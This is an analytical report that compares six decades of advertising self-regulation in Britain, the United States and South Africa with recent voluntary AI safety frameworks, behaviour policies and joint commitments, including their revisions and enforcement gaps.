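# What Advertising Self-Regulation Reveals About Voluntary AI Conduct Codes

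## How advertising polices itself, and which AI codes resemble it

Under self-regulation, an industry writes, pays for and applies rules for its own conduct. The advertising industry has worked this way since the early 1960s in the United Kingdom and since 1971 in the United States. In each country the industry set up a self-regulatory body that applies the industry's code, hears complaints about advertisements and tells advertisers which ones to change or withdraw.

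Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish voluntary rules. Some describe how a company will test its most powerful models, and others describe how a chatbot should behave. These documents are a few years old at most, so there is no long record yet of companies keeping or breaking them. Advertising has such a record, covering six decades in two rather different national systems.

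### The British system

Three organisations share the work of advertising self-regulation in the UK. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for advertisements outside television and radio. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an advertisement has broken the code. The Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof) collects the money to fund both.

The law had regulated television advertisements since commercial broadcasting started in 1955, but, according to a UK government case study of the ASA, no such law covered other media. The industry responded by forming CAP in 1961 and publishing the first edition of its code. The ASA followed in 1962 as an independent body to administer the code. The Molony Committee, an official inquiry into consumer protection that reported the same year, endorsed voluntary control of non-broadcast advertising, provided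 the system maintained its quality and independence.

CAP's members represent advertisers, agencies, media owners and direct marketers, but the ASA Council makes the judgements. According to the ASA's *The self-regulatory system*, the council has 12 members, most of them unconnected with marketing, who serve at most two three-year terms. The ASA's chair, who also has no connection with the marketing business, appoints them. Asbof, whose members are advertisers, agencies, media companies and their trade associations, appoints the chair. The industry therefore chooses the person who appoints the council, but not the council members themselves. The ASA and CAP share a staff, which makes recommendations to both, though each body reaches its own decision.

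The system separates writing the rules from judging advertisements, and that separation has legal weight. *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules* (Young, 2026), relying largely on a statement on behalf of the company that sued, reports a December 2026 ruling that CAP had no lawful power to judge advertisements itself. The ASA has no power to fine anyone and depends heavily on publishers and other media owners, who accept the council's rulings as binding.

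The ASA's money comes mostly from a small levy. Since 1975 advertisers have paid 0.1% on top of their spending on display advertising, so a £1,000 poster campaign yields £1. The agency that buys the space adds the levy to its invoice and passes the proceeds to Asbof every quarter. Direct mail carries a separate levy of 0.2%, which the Royal Mail collects, and a sister board called Basbof receives the 0.1% on television and radio advertising. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor the two boards know which advertisers pay. This is deliberate, so that the ASA cannot favour its funders. Advertisers can choose not to pay the levy, but they must still follow the code, and the ASA publishes rulings against them whether or not they pay.

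The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* lists income of £12.57 million for the year. The two boards supplied £11.12 million of this, and digital platforms paid £1.03 million through a European association of advertising regulators. The ASA spent slightly more than it received. A larger problem is that the levy is collected through agency invoices, while about three quarters of UK advertising spending is now online, where many advertisers buy space directly from the platform. Asbof has set up a taskforce to find a replacement for the levy. Google and Meta support the taskforce and have provided interim funding, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. ISBA's *Supporting the ASA* (2026), an event notice for advertisers, described a long-term solution as within reach that October.

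Anonymity helps protect the ASA's independence from ordinary advertisers who pay the levy, but it does not cover platform funding. The ASA's own website names Google, Meta and TikTok, which sell much of the advertising space, as contributors.

Television and radio advertising is instead co-regulated, meaning that a public authority delegates day-to-day enforcement to an industry body and keeps the final say. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is legally responsible for broadcast advertising standards, but it has contracted the daily work to the ASA since November 2004. A sister committee of CAP writes the broadcast code, and Ofcom approves major changes to it, according to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*.

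Ofcom is also a statutory backstop, a public authority with legal powers to act when self-regulation fails. If a broadcaster keeps running advertisements that break the code, Ofcom can fine it or take away its licence. For non-broadcast advertising, the ASA can refer a persistent offender to Trading Standards, local government's consumer-protection officers, who can ask a court for an injunction. The ASA says it rarely needs to refer anyone to either body.

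### The American system

The founders of the American system modelled it on the British one, according to the American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, a 2015 assessment by 59 of the system's users and supporters. The American system now looks more like a private court. In 1971, three advertising trade associations and the Council of Better Business Bureaus created the National Advertising Division (NAD), which investigates and decides cases about the truth of national advertising, and the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), which hears appeals. Both are now part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation with no government affiliation.

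Anyone may bring a challenge, but companies pay a fee that rises with their revenue. For the quickest type of case, BBB National Programs' *Challenge process* lists a fee of $12,600 for a corporate partner with annual revenue under $250 million and $44,520 for one with revenue above $5 billion. Companies that are not partners pay more, though BBB National Programs can waive fees for hardship.

Most National Advertising Division (NAD) cases are disputes between competitors. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 143 closed cases, including checks on compliance with earlier decisions. Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD's own monitoring produced 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. In the same year, Britain's ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints from the public about 25,397 advertisements, according to its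 *Annual Report 2025*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a British complaint can come from a single viewer at no cost, while an American challenge may involve consumer surveys, laboratory tests and lawyers on both sides. Still, the gap gives a fair idea of whom each system serves from day to day.

An advertiser may refuse to take part in a NAD case, or may take part and then reject the decision. NAD then announces the refusal and refers the matter to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising. The FTC is therefore the American statutory backstop. Because it does not supervise NAD under contract, as Ofcom supervises the ASA, the American arrangement is self-regulation rather than co-regulation.

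Appeals go to a panel that NARB draws from its 2026 pool of 93 members. According to BBB National Programs (2026), a panel normally has five people: three from national advertisers, one from an agency and one from outside the industry, often an academic. Trade associations and BBB National Programs nominate the members. Industry therefore normally holds four of the five seats on an American appeal panel, whereas outsiders hold most of the seats on the ASA Council.

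The funding is also harder to trace than in Britain. The bar association's group listed partnership dues, filing fees, subscriptions to the archive of decisions, conference income and occasional sums from class-action settlements. Some members complained that they did not know what share of their dues reached NAD, and the group could find no account of how NAD divided its budget between competitors' cases and its own. These critics thought the system worked well, which makes their complaint more telling. However, it predates BBB National Programs' takeover and concerns the earlier parent's finances.

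### Why an industry restrains itself

An advertiser who exaggerates keeps the extra sales, while all advertisers share the damage to public trust in advertising. Each firm would be better off if all of them were honest, but none has much reason to go first. A shared code, with somebody to apply it, is one way to solve this problem. The ASA gives a similar explanation for why advertisers support it, saying that people who trust advertising respond to it and that firms want their competitors to follow the same rules. It adds that the system costs less than going to court.

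That is a regulator's account of its own usefulness, so one would expect it to sound public-spirited. There is at least some evidence in the figures of a wish to restrain rivals. Competitors filed about three quarters of NAD's cases in 2025, and a company that pays thousands of dollars to file a challenge presumably wants to stop a rival's claim. Consumers also benefit when the claim was false, but only incidentally.

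Fear of legislation is the best-attested motive because parties with different interests all describe it. The ASA acknowledges that the industry adopted its code partly to make further laws unnecessary. The UK government notes that a failure to protect consumers might have led to a statute. BBB National Programs says NAD began amid calls for government regulation of advertising. A 2026 discussion hosted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, with speakers from the ASA, Google and the European association of advertising regulators, began with the same account, although the panel thought speed and expertise were now the better argument for self-regulation. The European speaker, Tudor Mando, said self-regulation struggles when the law leaves no room for independent oversight or when the industry will not back it with money and moral support.

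An early episode in the United States shows the effect of this pressure. NAD and NARB at first kept their cases private and publicised them only when an advertiser defied a final decision. In 1972 the Washington editor of the trade paper *Advertising Age* objected that secrecy spared advertisers embarrassment but also hid incompetence. As criticism grew, the two bodies began to publish their decisions and name the parties. According to the American Bar Association, the change helped win over sceptics at the FTC, the agency best placed to regulate advertising if the industry did not.

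A self-regulatory body that exists partly to keep legislators away, and is funded by the firms it judges, has reasons to be lenient with them. When a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees, this is called capture. It can happen to government agencies too, but a self-regulatory body is at greater risk from the start. The anonymous levy and the outsiders on the ASA Council are both meant to prevent it.

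### Three kinds of AI conduct code

In this report, an AI conduct code is any voluntary document in which AI companies say how they or their models will behave. The three main kinds differ in who writes them and what they govern.

A behaviour policy is a company's published set of rules for what its AI models should and should not do, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the first version of its policy, the Model Spec, in May 2024.

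A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its strongest models and responding if they prove dangerous. The AI company Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

A joint commitment is a pledge that several AI companies sign together, usually at a government's invitation. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies. These included testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, public reporting of what models can do, and ways of marking AI-generated content.

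The joint commitment is closest to the CAP code in authorship, because competitors accept a common text. In the first two kinds, a single company writes the code for itself, much as an advertiser might set internal rules for its own marketing department. These are self-regulation only in a loose sense, because the "self" is one firm rather than an industry.

### Earlier proposals to copy the model

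BBB National Programs, which runs the American system of advertising self-regulation, has already done much to promote the comparison between advertising and AI. Its president, Eric Reicin, argued in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation suits emerging technologies such as generative AI because it can adapt quickly. A second article, BBB National Programs' *Industry Self-Regulation* (spring 2024), placed self-regulation between a company's internal compliance work and binding law. It pointed to principles for using AI in hiring that the organisation had developed with large employers, and presented self-regulation as an aid to government, not a substitute for it.

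BBB National Programs has a stake in the answer because it is the model's most experienced advocate and would also be a supplier of it, though this doesn't make its argument wrong. The 2024 article disclosed that the organization was "exploring the option of becoming an independent accountability mechanism" for AI. It earns fees from the disputes it hears, and its network includes more than 120 corporations, law firms and associations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the chance to shape the future of industry self-regulation among the benefits of partnership.

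The organisation has since moved towards a programme of its own. Its charitable foundation plans to bring together chatbot developers, consumer brands and others to explore standards that protect young users (Center for Industry Self-Regulation, *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*). The Center's May 2026 slides, *AI Companion Tech Governance*, list the harms of concern, including unhealthy emotional attachment, compulsive use and encouragement of self-harm.

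In 2024, Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, proposed a more ambitious version. MediaPost's *Analyst Advocates NARB Self-Reg Model For Generative AI Advertising* reports that Frank wanted a body modeled on NARB to review and approve the large models underlying generative AI before companies sold them. Its members would come from the big AI laboratories, government, universities, the law and the public. Membership would be voluntary, but Frank expected that companies refusing to comply would be referred to a government agency, that insurers would not cover unapproved products, and that public bodies would not buy them.

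This goes well beyond what NARB does, since NARB only hears appeals over claims that advertisers have already made and approves nothing in advance. A closer precedent is in Britain, where broadcasters need a licence and two organisations, Clearcast and the Radio Advertising Clearance Centre, check television and radio advertisements before they go out. Frank's interest is less direct than BBB National Programs'. Gartner sells research and advice to businesses, including companies that buy and sell AI, and these clients would want guidance on any new approval scheme, but Frank was not offering to run one.

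Linda Griffin, a vice president for public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took the opposite view. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, written three weeks after the White House announcement, Griffin (2023) called such promises a "handshake agreement" that companies would probably break. Griffin objected that the commitments had no enforceable penalties and no watchdog, and that academics and civil society had had little part in writing them. Griffin did not discuss advertising, but drew on the history of the internet and social media, where, by this account, companies had ignored their own rules for decades.

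Mozilla also has an interest here. It competes with some of the companies that signed, and Griffin asked for "mission oriented corporations" to be included, which is how Mozilla would describe itself.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Griffin objects to promises that nobody checks. BBB National Programs proposes to do the checking, and both it and Frank want government to back the arrangement in some way. They still dispute whether a checker paid by the industry can be trusted, and how much the arrangement depends on the public authority behind it. Both questions concern specific parts of a system and can be asked of any voluntary code.

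### Seven questions for a voluntary code

1. What do the rules cover, and who can rewrite them?
2. Which companies does the code bind, and which can stay outside it?
3. How does anyone find out that a company has broken the rules?
4. Who decides whether a breach took place, and who pays and appoints them?
5. What does a breach cost the company, in money, publicity or access to customers?
6. What public authority can act, and under what law, if the company ignores the ruling?
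7. Did companies behave differently because of the code?

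## What the rules cover and who can rewrite them

A company can keep every promise in its code and still cause the harm the code appears to address, because the wording may not cover that harm. American alcohol advertising is an unusually clear example because the relevant rule is numerical.

### The 28.4% rule for alcohol

The American beer, spirits and wine industries each have a trade association with a voluntary advertising code. *Harmful Marketing* (Westling, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies promise under these codes not to advertise in print, television, radio or digital media where more than 28.4% of the audience is under 21, the legal drinking age.

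Under the code, a brewer may advertise on a television programme with 10 million viewers, 28% of them under age, but not on one with 100,000 viewers, 60% of them under age. The permitted advertisement would reach 2.8 million under-age viewers, about 47 times the 60,000 that the barred one would reach.

The small programme could become acceptable without losing any young viewers. If 112,000 more adults watched, the same 60,000 young people would make up 28.3% of the audience, and the brewer could buy the slot.

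A brewer that advertises on a programme with a mostly under-age audience probably wants young customers, so the percentage is a fair test of whom the advertiser is aiming at, though a poor test of how many young people see the advertisement. A cap of, say, 100,000 under-age viewers per placement would reverse both results, barring the big programme and allowing the small one. It would also stop the brewer from reaching 7.2 million adults who may lawfully drink, which is presumably one reason the industry did not choose it.

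Companies have not always kept even to the percentage threshold. Westling and colleagues cite research that found alcohol advertisements exceeding it between 2005 and 2012, mostly on cable television, and increasingly often between 2013 and 2018. They blame the lack of independent oversight, though they also want much stricter regulation of marketing in general, so they are hardly neutral. But the 2.8 million in the example would see the advertisement even if every company complied.

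In 1998, American tobacco companies accepted a legal settlement, the Master Settlement Agreement, that banned cartoon characters from cigarette marketing and removed cigarette advertisements from billboards and public transport. Anyone can tell that a cigarette billboard breaks these rules without measuring its audience. The companies also can't rewrite the settlement by themselves, whereas the alcohol associations can rewrite their own codes.

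### What counts as severe harm in an AI safety framework

AI safety frameworks also have thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index compares the harms that five of them say they want to prevent. Three of the five give figures, which differ widely.

| Company and document | Harm the document is meant to prevent |
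|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
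| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm and "significant but not severe" harm, with no figures |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Eight described outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risk, and loss of control, with no overall figure |

An attack in which AI helped to kill 60 people would pass the figure in Anthropic's document but fall short of xAI's and far short of OpenAI's. If a fault in AI-controlled hospital equipment killed 200 people, the toll would exceed xAI's figure, but the incident would fall outside the company's definition, which mentions only weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

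Deaths that happen one at a time do not meet any of the thresholds. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. The number of such deaths could grow very large without any single incident killing 50 people, although Anthropic's definition leaves some room for other kinds of large-scale harm. One of the index's reviewers criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

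The companies could fairly answer that a safety framework is for catastrophes and that other rules cover everyday harm. That answer holds only if the other rules exist, so it is worth reading all of a company's documents before deciding that something is missing.

Whoever writes a framework also chooses which abilities to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, but made them voluntary with this version. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

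Some rules apply only once a company releases a model to outsiders. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers released models but extends to some internal uses. Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, while its rules on AI research and misaligned models also cover high-risk use inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, but it requires extra safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, whether or not it plans to release them.

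A numerical threshold does not help much if crossing it has no set consequence. xAI has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but according to the index, its framework does not specify which safeguards employees must apply when a model fails. The framework also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test has identified. The alcohol rule has faults, but its consequence is definite, because an advertiser who follows it does not buy the slot.

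### Limits on use

The same reading applies to a behaviour policy or to a company's rules on what customers may do with its models. The institute credits companies for their openness in publishing detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, and it praises Anthropic in particular. But a public rule can still be narrow, even if it has no exceptions.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, all once banned military applications but reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept firm limits against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Because of these limits, in February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

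The two limits still allow the military to use AI to help choose targets. News reports linked Anthropic's technology to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know how the military had used the system, but said that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, objected in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that the safeguards concerned types of use and ignored outcomes. A human can approve a mistaken target, so a company can follow its rule on autonomous weapons while its model contributes to a disaster.

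### From the Seoul commitments to the revised frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it will keep risks below them, and to check whether it has crossed them. If a company cannot reduce the risk enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

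Each company sets its own thresholds for that last promise, so it is less absolute than it sounds. A company can base them on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. A company that rewrites its thresholds also changes what the joint promise requires of it, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that the other signatories have a say. The French company Mistral signed the commitments but has not published a framework, so outsiders cannot tell which risks it would refuse to take.

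Anthropic had already made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes how that version worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. If it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

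Anthropic replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now separates what it thinks every developer should do from what it will do alone, and the institute describes the company's own commitments as less ambitious. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitment on known chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is to maintain or improve its existing protections. For the risk that a model might sabotage important work, it mostly commits to investigating and to sharing more of what it finds.

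Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. According to Nong, it will now only consider pausing, and only if its competitors do the same. The policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its rivals. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can approve it.

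The revised policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The institute calls the outside review a positive change, though the reviewer will not assess whether the decisions made under those procedures were safe.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contains a more limited escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and explain why it believes they are stronger. These conditions are meaningful, but OpenAI itself would make the difficult judgments about overall risk and whose safeguards are stronger.

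The institute also concludes that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta has "backslid" on its own commitments. Nong went further in the interview with Krishan, saying both companies had voided the commitments entirely. Yet a revised code can cover more risks while promising less about each. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta's now has provisions on losing control of a model.

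### Who can make the changes

Frameworks change often. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website and provides marked-up copies showing the changes in several of them. It lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, which replaced the original promise to pause, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves.

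The companies themselves start revisions to their rules. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates, while at Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for them, supervised by the Chief AI Officer. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. Major changes to Britain's broadcast code need Ofcom's consent, but in its comparison the institute mentions no outside body that must consent before an AI company weakens a rule.

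Some American states now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and companies have begun to write separate documents to comply. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those additional practices are presumably the easiest for a company to drop.

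### The review behind the July 2026 reports

In July 2026, public radio stations in the United States carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which introduced an interview with a correspondent from the news site Axios. Axios had published its own article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Both pieces drew on the Future of Life Institute's index, so neither independently confirms its findings.

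For the index, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones. Anthropic came first with a C+.

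The institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose and could not verify their claims. This matters a good deal for grades on things like the quality of a company's internal testing, but less for the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pledges to pause, because anyone can check that by comparing old and new versions of the documents.

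Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute's priorities also affect the scores. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could have sound reasons for declining either request. Neither indicator bears on the pause pledges, though.

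According to the summary, "reviewers" thought the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute this view to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's clause, which allows an adjustment only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase.

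Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, even though their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it does not affect the finding about the four companies, which do not include Mistral.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their codes. If nobody could change a framework, some of its tests would soon stop measuring anything useful. Anthropic says that risk management in such a fast-moving field should be "iterative", meaning that the company expects to improve the rules as it learns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented that year's changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

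Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, defended the February 2026 revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. Karnofsky also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding.

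Both points seem right, and together they suggest reading the amendment clause before the promises. Anthropic did not necessarily break its policy by changing it, but its 2023 promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because the company could withdraw it just when it would be hardest to keep.

One way to tell a correction from a retreat is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if it had no competitors. It would still have a reason to replace a misleading test with a better one, or to raise a threshold after experiments show that an ability is less dangerous than it had feared. But if the only new fact is that a rival has not adopted the rule, the company has learned nothing about how dangerous its own model is.

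Suppose an Anthropic model has reached one of the company's thresholds, the necessary protections will take another six months, and a rival has just released a similar model without them. Anthropic would pause under its 2023 policy. Under the 2026 policy, it could argue that its model would add little to the risk the rival had already created, and release the model if the board and the trust agreed. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so this part of the revision weakens the policy.

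That does not make it a mistake. If a dangerous model is already on the market, a more careful company that pauses may protect few people and lose its customers to a less careful one. Even Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and was sharply critical of the companies, told Krishan that the people inside them "feel really trapped in this race". Tegmark proposes binding safety standards for everyone.

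OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation is harder to classify. Fortune noted that studies had found chatbots to be highly persuasive, but that this ability is not necessarily dangerous. In research at Cornell University and MIT, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. This is a reason not to treat every persuasive model as a threat, but it also shows that the ability is real, which seems to be a reason to keep measuring it. Calling the change a correction should rest on evidence that the tests were uninformative or the danger was small, and a preference for focusing on other risks doesn't quite provide that evidence.

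Promises that depend on what competitors do have a further weakness. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other does. They keep their word whether they both pause or both carry on. Nothing in the promises makes pausing more likely than carrying on, unless somebody sets a date and checks that both have stopped.

The companies' 2026 calls for a joint pause had this problem. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals left out what would trigger a pause, what would end it,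 and who would decide.

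## Who is bound by the code

The British advertising code applies even to companies that never agreed to it. A firm can refuse to pay the levy, stay out of every trade association and ignore the ASA's letters, but it may still struggle to rent a billboard after the ASA Council rules against it, because billboard owners follow the code. These owners are gatekeepers, meaning businesses that can enforce a rule by refusing to carry a product or advertisement.

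### How media owners enforce the code

Media owners' trade associations belong to CAP, and their members write the code into their terms for accepting advertising, according to CAP's January 2025 compliance procedures. An advertiser who buys a page in a magazine therefore agrees to the code. If the advertiser later defies a ruling, CAP can send media owners an "ad alert" advising them to withhold space. It can also ask the Royal Mail to withdraw the advertiser's bulk discount, which the ASA says can make a direct-mail campaign prohibitively expensive. Poster companies can insist on checking a serious or persistent offender's posters in advance for up to two years.

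Broadcasters have less choice, since their licences require them to enforce ASA rulings. The arrangement is again voluntary online, where Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have agreed to act swiftly to remove an advertisement when CAP notifies them of a clear breach.

In practice, the code is strongest against advertisers who need someone else's advertising space, because gatekeepers have little control over a company's own website. If a misleading claim appears there, the ASA can publish the company's name, try to raise that notice in search results, and ask search engines to drop paid advertisements that link to the page, but the page stays up unless the company changes it.

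A vaping campaign by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) shows how many firms a self-regulatory body can reach at once. In 2023 more than 150 vaping brands received a notice that they must not advertise on TikTok, and later monitoring suggested that the platform carried less prohibited content, according to HSF Kramer's *ASA publishes its annual report for 2023* (2024). None of the brands had to sign anything first. The evidence of success comes from the ASA itself, though, and prohibited content may have fallen on TikTok because some brands moved their advertising elsewhere. The ASA planned a notice covering all social media for 2024.

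### A dispute over soap in South Africa

South Africa's Advertising Regulatory Board applies a similar code, and the board's members must refuse advertisements that break it. In December 2019 Colgate-Palmolive, a member, complained to the board about Bliss Brands, a competitor that had never joined. Colgate said the packaging of Bliss's Securex soap imitated that of its own Protex.

The board told Bliss that it did not have to respond and asked it to say if it did not accept the board's authority. Bliss raised no objection and defended its packaging. It won the first round, lost on appeal, and lost again before the board's final appeal committee, where the chair cast the deciding vote. The committee ordered Bliss to stop distributing the packaging.

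Bliss then went to the High Court, at first without questioning the board's right to hear the case. The judge raised that question unprompted and decided that the board could not rule on outsiders' advertising under any circumstances. *The Advertising Regulatory Board's Jurisdiction* (Radu, Mahomedy and Mafuyeka, 2025) explains that the High Court treated the ad alert as the source of the board's coercive power over outsiders. Bliss compared the alert to an indirect boycott. The comparison has some merit, because the board's invitation to stay away means little if the board can close off most of the places where a company would advertise.

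The country's Supreme Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Advertising Regulatory Board NPC and Others v Bliss Brands (Pty) Ltd* (2022). It agreed that the board cannot give orders to or punish outsiders who have not accepted its authority, but held that the board may examine anyone's advertisement and tell its own members whether to carry it. The court based this power on the members' constitutional rights to freedom of expression and association. A newspaper may refuse an advertisement on its own, so it may also join with others and let a panel of experts decide for all of them. The board did not need a statute for this, because South African law allows a private body to make such decisions under an agreement or its own founding document.

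The judges also relied on gaps in the board's coverage. The High Court had assumed that the board's members made up all of the South African media. The appeal judges found no proper evidence of that, and pointed out that an outsider could still advertise on its own website, on Facebook or Instagram, or through media companies that had not joined.

That reasoning weakens as a self-regulatory body signs up more of the media. Its code becomes more effective against outsiders, and it becomes harder to say that they are free to advertise elsewhere. In Britain, Meta has agreed to remove advertisements when CAP notifies it, so a court could hardly tell an excluded advertiser to use Facebook instead.

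In June 2023 the Constitutional Court of South Africa, in *Case CCT132/22* (2023), refused to hear a further appeal. Bliss argued that objecting to the board's authority would have been futile, because the board could have ruled without Bliss's participation and issued an ad alert anyway. The court replied that some outsiders freely choose to take part, so each case depends on its facts. Bliss had plainly consented, and had even asked for six months to change the packaging if it lost. The court therefore left the wider question about outsiders undecided.

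The 2022 judgment still stands, as the ARB announced in Pondoland Times' *Application for leave to appeal brought against the ARB by Bliss Brands*. Its chief executive called the outcome "a victory for the consumer", though the dispute was between two soap companies.

An outsider that ignores the board altogether is in a better legal position than Bliss was, because the board's ruling would not bind it. The board's members would have to refuse the advertisement, but nobody in the case showed that an ad alert would stop shops from selling the soap. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* (Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein, 2026) calls this gap a key limitation of the system. The paper favours stronger public regulation of food marketing to children, but the gap it describes follows directly from the appeal court's decision.

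### The British case against CAP

British companies spent more than £14 billion on search advertising and nearly £13 billion on online display advertising in 2023, according to figures CAP cites. The ASA Council cannot judge every doubtful advertisement in a market of that size, so CAP's staff deal with some directly when they believe a breach is so clear that the rule cannot reasonably be read another way.

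Tax Returned Ltd, a company that helps employees reclaim overpaid tax, challenged this practice in court. Most of the details come from the company's own statement, as reported by Young. In February 2024, at the start of its busiest season, the company found that Meta had rejected its most successful advertisement, which had been running for about six years. It later learned that CAP had reported the advertisement to Meta while presenting itself as the ASA. CAP had given the company no warning or chance to reply.

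After the court allowed the case to proceed, CAP conceded that the advertisement, which it had thought clearly in breach, had never broken the code. It also conceded that its findings had been irrational and that it had breached natural justice and the company's right to freedom of expression. According to the company, CAP had also reported advertisements for mini-heaters, whisky investments and vaping products without telling the advertisers. That doesn't show that those decisions were wrong, but advertisers who aren't told can't point out mistakes.

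CAP did not concede that it lacked the power to judge advertisements and enforce its decisions, so the court had to decide. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on expression must be "prescribed by law". By the company's account, Mrs Justice Ellenbogen found that CAP's powers had no basis in domestic law and would lack the quality the convention requires of a law even if they had one. She objected to a single industry body acting as "rule-maker, interpreter, adjudicator and enforcer", and did not accept that long practice could create the power. CAP must publish the order and a link to the judgment on its website for at least a year. The company's claim for damages goes to another part of the High Court.

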